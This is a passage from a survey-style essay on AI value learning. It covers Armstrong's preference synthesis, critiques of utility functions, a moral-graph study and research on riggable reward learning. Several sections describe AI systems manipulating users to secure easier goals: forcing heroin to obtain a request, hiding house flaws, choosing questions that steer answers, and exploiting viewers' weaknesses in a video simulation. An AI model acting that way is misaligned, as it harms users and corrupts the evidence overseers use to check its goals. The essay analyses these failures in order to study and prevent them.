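Armstrong admits that the synthesis could be done in many ways, and he wants an adequate result more than an elegant one. He hopes that any reasonable version would avoid disasters, because people's partial preferences include strong ones against being killed or left entirely alone. That is plausible, but it doesn't help with the crisps example, where the answer depends on the choice of rule.

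The procedure is meant to correct factual mistakes but not bad values, so a bigot's utility function will still be bigoted. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system would record happiness and respect as his preferences and steer him away from that person.

One reader doubted that a system could extend partial preferences to new situations. He valued pleasant conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step, working out what the person's concepts refer to.

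Charlie Steiner, who was sympathetic to the project, thought it relied too much on parts designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition had spent years designing features by hand, and then large networks with more computing power did better without those features. He suspected the same might happen in value learning. He also thought the agenda hid much of the difficulty in its first step. To extract a partial preference from a remark, a system must know how the speaker was picturing the situation, which already requires much of the human ability to interpret people.

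Steiner's sharpest criticism is that people often state meta-preferences, about how to settle conflicts among their values, that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Since the agenda collects answers to small, separate questions, it builds no overall model of the person that could show which of these statements to distrust. A commenter suggested that the system could look for cases where plausible readings of the person's values disagree, and ask about those. Steiner replied that people's answers about unfamiliar cases are too contradictory to settle the matter.

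Language models have since strengthened the case against hand-designed parts, because they can interpret a remark about crisps without a separate module for partial preferences. The criticism of meta-preferences still applies. In the table, one statement about cravings reverses the result, and the man with the blocking software would say the same about his wish for love.

### Preferences that may not fit on one scale

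Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the utility function itself. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a richer one with no political freedom may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, and it may well not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and either the two numbers are equal or one is larger.

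Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they need them. In their model, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as health and pleasure, then tries to trade these off in a way that depends on the context, and finally decides. If so, the woman may have made a different trade-off each time she judged the crisps, rather than giving two noisy reports of one stored preference. The average of her two verdicts could then reflect a trade-off she has never made.

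They accept a single scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. For an assistant that helps someone across her whole life, they instead propose aiming for the standards of a good assistant. When the options are hard to compare, such an assistant would help her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best.

Armstrong knows that human preferences are far from a utility function. He wants one because he expects preferences to become fixed eventually, and thinks that utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preference when an agent can modify itself. That reason may matter for a very powerful AI, but it matters little for a shopping assistant, which can ask whether to buy the crisps this week.

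### Disagreements between people

*Combining individual preference utility functions* points out that many people have preferences about how others live, including wishes to spread their religion or culture. The obvious way to combine people's utility functions is to weight each by how strongly the person feels and add them, but then a congregation's wishes about whom a man loves could outweigh his own.

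Chatbot developers already pool judgements when they fit one reward model to many people's ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the pooled model will treat it as harmless. They suggest sometimes giving the people most affected by the harm more weight, or even a veto. They also distinguish what raters would enjoy from what raters think is right. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, though some of them might still think it shouldn't.

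In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people which of two values it is wiser to choose by in a given situation, instead of adding up their opinions. This is a rationality judgement about a way of choosing, and it allows someone to say that another person's value improves on her own.

The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and one from someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its answer.

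Some participants began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 then asked them about choices they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person paid attention to. It used their answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making a choice based on a particular value. One participant's criterion was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card.

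GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who had moved from choosing by one card to choosing by another. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Becoming wiser meant that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

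Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to find the wisest values in each context. Suppose one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A. PageRank gives D some of the credit from the first vote, which a simple count would not do. A value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from the group of women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand, though one value is weak evidence.

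Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. The arrows were nearly consistent, with only one small cycle. The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, which they say happened about 4% of the time.

Some of this agreement comes from asking what a chatbot should do. People who disagree completely about abortion can agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl talk to someone she trusts. That agreement is useful to the chatbot's developers, but it does not reduce the disagreement about abortion.

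The stories are a bigger concern because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A good check would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story about the reverse change. If they also said the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect how persuasive the story was.

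The same doubt applies to the interviews, where participants said they came out with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. GPT-4 may have helped them find the value behind the slogan, or it may have suggested a milder value that they accepted. Participants felt well represented, but that doesn't show which happened, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given.

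### When a system gains from the answer

Unlike GPT-4, which had no incentive to favour any particular value, a system that tries to satisfy the preferences it is learning has an incentive to favour those that are easier to satisfy.

An AI can influence a person's answer just by choosing which question to ask. Suppose that when a woman sees only two options, she picks the beach over the city, the city over the mountains, and the mountains over the beach. A travel assistant that can book beach holidays most easily can ask her to choose between the beach and the city. She will sincerely pick the beach, and the assistant will record that preference, even though she would have picked the mountains over the beach.

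Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that a system capable enough to predict and manipulate people could get them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. He was criticising cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person knows her reward function and an AI tries to maximise it while inferring it from her behaviour. In his extreme example, a system forces heroin on someone, who then asks for more. If the system assumes that people are always rational, it can conclude that she likes heroin in those circumstances.

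In the discussion under Armstrong's essay, Christiano objected that a sensibly built learner would not do this. It would treat her values as fixed before it first acts, and her words as evidence of them. If it knows that heroin caused her request, it will discount the request. If it doesn't know, it has no reason to give her heroin to get the request.

Another commenter, jessicata, gave an example in which the learner thinks there is a 40% chance that the woman likes heroin, making it worth 5 to her, and a 60% chance that she dislikes it, making it worth −5. The learner also expects what she says to be right 80% of the time, whether or not she has had heroin. Giving her heroin then has an expected value of −1 and doesn't make her answer more informative, so the learner doesn't do it. According to jessicata, the manipulation appears only if the learner uses one model to predict what she will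 say and another, inconsistent model to interpret it.

Armstrong replied that he had not seen a decent proposal for the kind of learner Christiano described. Christiano agreed that it would be very hard to specify how people's words depend on their values.

Treating a client's values as fixed doesn't prevent every problem. A robot that builds houses might assume that its client always acts in her own best interests, so if she minded hidden flaws, she would look for them and refuse the house. If the robot hides a flaw and she accepts the house without noticing it, the robot will conclude that she doesn't mind hidden flaws.

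Christiano's defence also doesn't cover a system whose training simply rewards favourable verdicts, because a higher rating then counts as success however the system obtained it. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues shows that training on verdicts can reward a system for misleading people. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied show that a chatbot can affect users' values as well as their beliefs. Neither study ran the more direct test of measuring people's values before and after they used a chatbot and comparing them with a group that didn't use one.

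Even well-meaning designers may be tempted to let an AI influence people's judgements. Armstrong expects that if an AI tells people "this is what you really prefer", they will tend to answer "no", just because a machine said it. He suggested that if the designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. A deeper problem is that if the AI may nudge people until they agree, their agreement is no longer evidence that it got their preferences right.

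### Relying on what people would have said

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of when a system learns a goal and when it partly chooses one. In the main example, a child asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child with that goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with that goal.

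| What the parents would say | What the child does by asking | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Discovers a fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Can't make "banker" more likely, but picks the goal when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it | Chooses a goal by choosing a parent | Riggable |

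A process is unriggable if nothing the system does can change, on average, the reward function it will end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which world the system is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the system has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The system's actions can change how much it knows about the world, but not which reward function goes with each world. Christiano's learner, with values fixed in advance, fits this description.

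An AI can still influence an unriggable learning process to give itself an easier goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals it would have as white and as black. The chance that its goal is for white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, its goal is for its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve because it can lose on purpose.

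Riggable processes can be worse. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. The child accepts a lower reward under either career in order to end up with the easier goal.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the system's interference. An AI told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if we instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had we never switched it on.

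They tested this on a small grid, where a simulated agent could visit either parent before collecting money or a stethoscope. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The corrected agent pursued whatever goal the mother would have given it if it had gone straight to her, and they scored both agents by that goal.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it credits itself with | Its true reward | Corrected agent's reward |
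|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor". As long as it asked neither, its rules treated the two goals as equally likely, so it counted half the value of the money. An assistant could do the same with rationality judgements. If it can predict that a woman will call her late-night shopping a mistake, and only the judgements she states count, it does best by never asking her.

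In the crisps example, the remedy would have the assistant go by what the woman would have said about them if it had never spoken to her. This removes the reward for persuasion, but it also discards good influence. If she had misread the packet and the assistant corrected her, her new verdict is better than her old one. The mathematics allows for this, because designers can choose any default behaviour for the assistant in the imagined case, including neutral reporting of the facts. Deciding what counts as neutral, however, requires a normative assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in someone's values.

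Making a learning process unriggable also makes it less flexible. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would therefore have to get much of the definition right in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. But they collect judgements partly because they expect to get such definitions wrong and want to correct them later.

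An assistant that earns more reward under some instructions than others has a reason to talk its user into the easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss removing that reason by building the assistant to have no preference between outcomes that follow from different instructions. It would still try to do each task well, but would gain nothing by changing the task. They say it remains unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

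### A model of someone's weaknesses

The robot builder misread its client because it had no model of what she overlooks. With such a model, it could infer that she accepted the house only because she missed the flaw, but it could also hide future flaws where she would be likely to miss them.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* concludes that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Gorman and Armstrong reason that if an AI with its own aims knows only what people want, it has to offer them something they want in return for what it gets, whereas if it knows only their irrationalities, it can get its way only by exploiting them.

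They illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and succeeds if she watches it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to her preferences, such as its genre, and five that relate to her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. If a is the squared distance between the first five features and her preferences, and b is the squared distance between the other five and her weaknesses, she finishes the video with probability e^(−a−b). Watching it is worth 10 − 100a to her, where zero is the value of whatever she would have done instead.

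Suppose one video has a = 0.05 and b = 0.70. She would finish it 47% of the time, and it would be worth 5 to her. Another has a = 0.12 and b = 0.14. She would finish it 77% of the time, but it would leave her worse off by 2. A service that chooses videos by how likely she is to finish them would pick the second.

On average over 150 simulated users, a service with information about both preferences and weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4. A service that always chose the video the user would most prefer got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3. Among the services designed to get videos finished, the one that started with information about preferences alone did the least harm at first, and the one with information about weaknesses alone did the most.

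The simulation supports the warning about early harm, but it gives less support to keeping such knowledge from an AI. As the services learned from what users watched, all those whose goal was finished videos came to behave like the fully informed one. The service that started with information only about preferences got worse for its users because their viewing gradually revealed their weaknesses, so withholding the information only delayed the harm. In the long run, the service's goal determined whether the result was a gain of 3 or a loss of 2.4.

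Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn values directly instead of first learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. But the direct sources are people's ratings and statements, which also contain biases. The experiment by Horter and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn those biases from its annotators even if nobody intends to exploit anyone, and that correcting for them helps a great deal.

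Correcting for bias therefore seems worth the risk when the system's goal is to serve the user, and much less so when its goal is to sell her things or hold her attention. Gorman and Armstrong also point out that developers refine their assumptions by trial and error, so for a while an AI may have an accurate model of people's mistakes before its goal matches what they want. Developers could reduce the danger in that period by using rationality judgements only to clean the training data, without giving the system that talks to users a profile of each person's weaknesses. A video service could still learn those weaknesses from what people watch, but it would not get them from a user's own admission that she can't resist cliffhangers.
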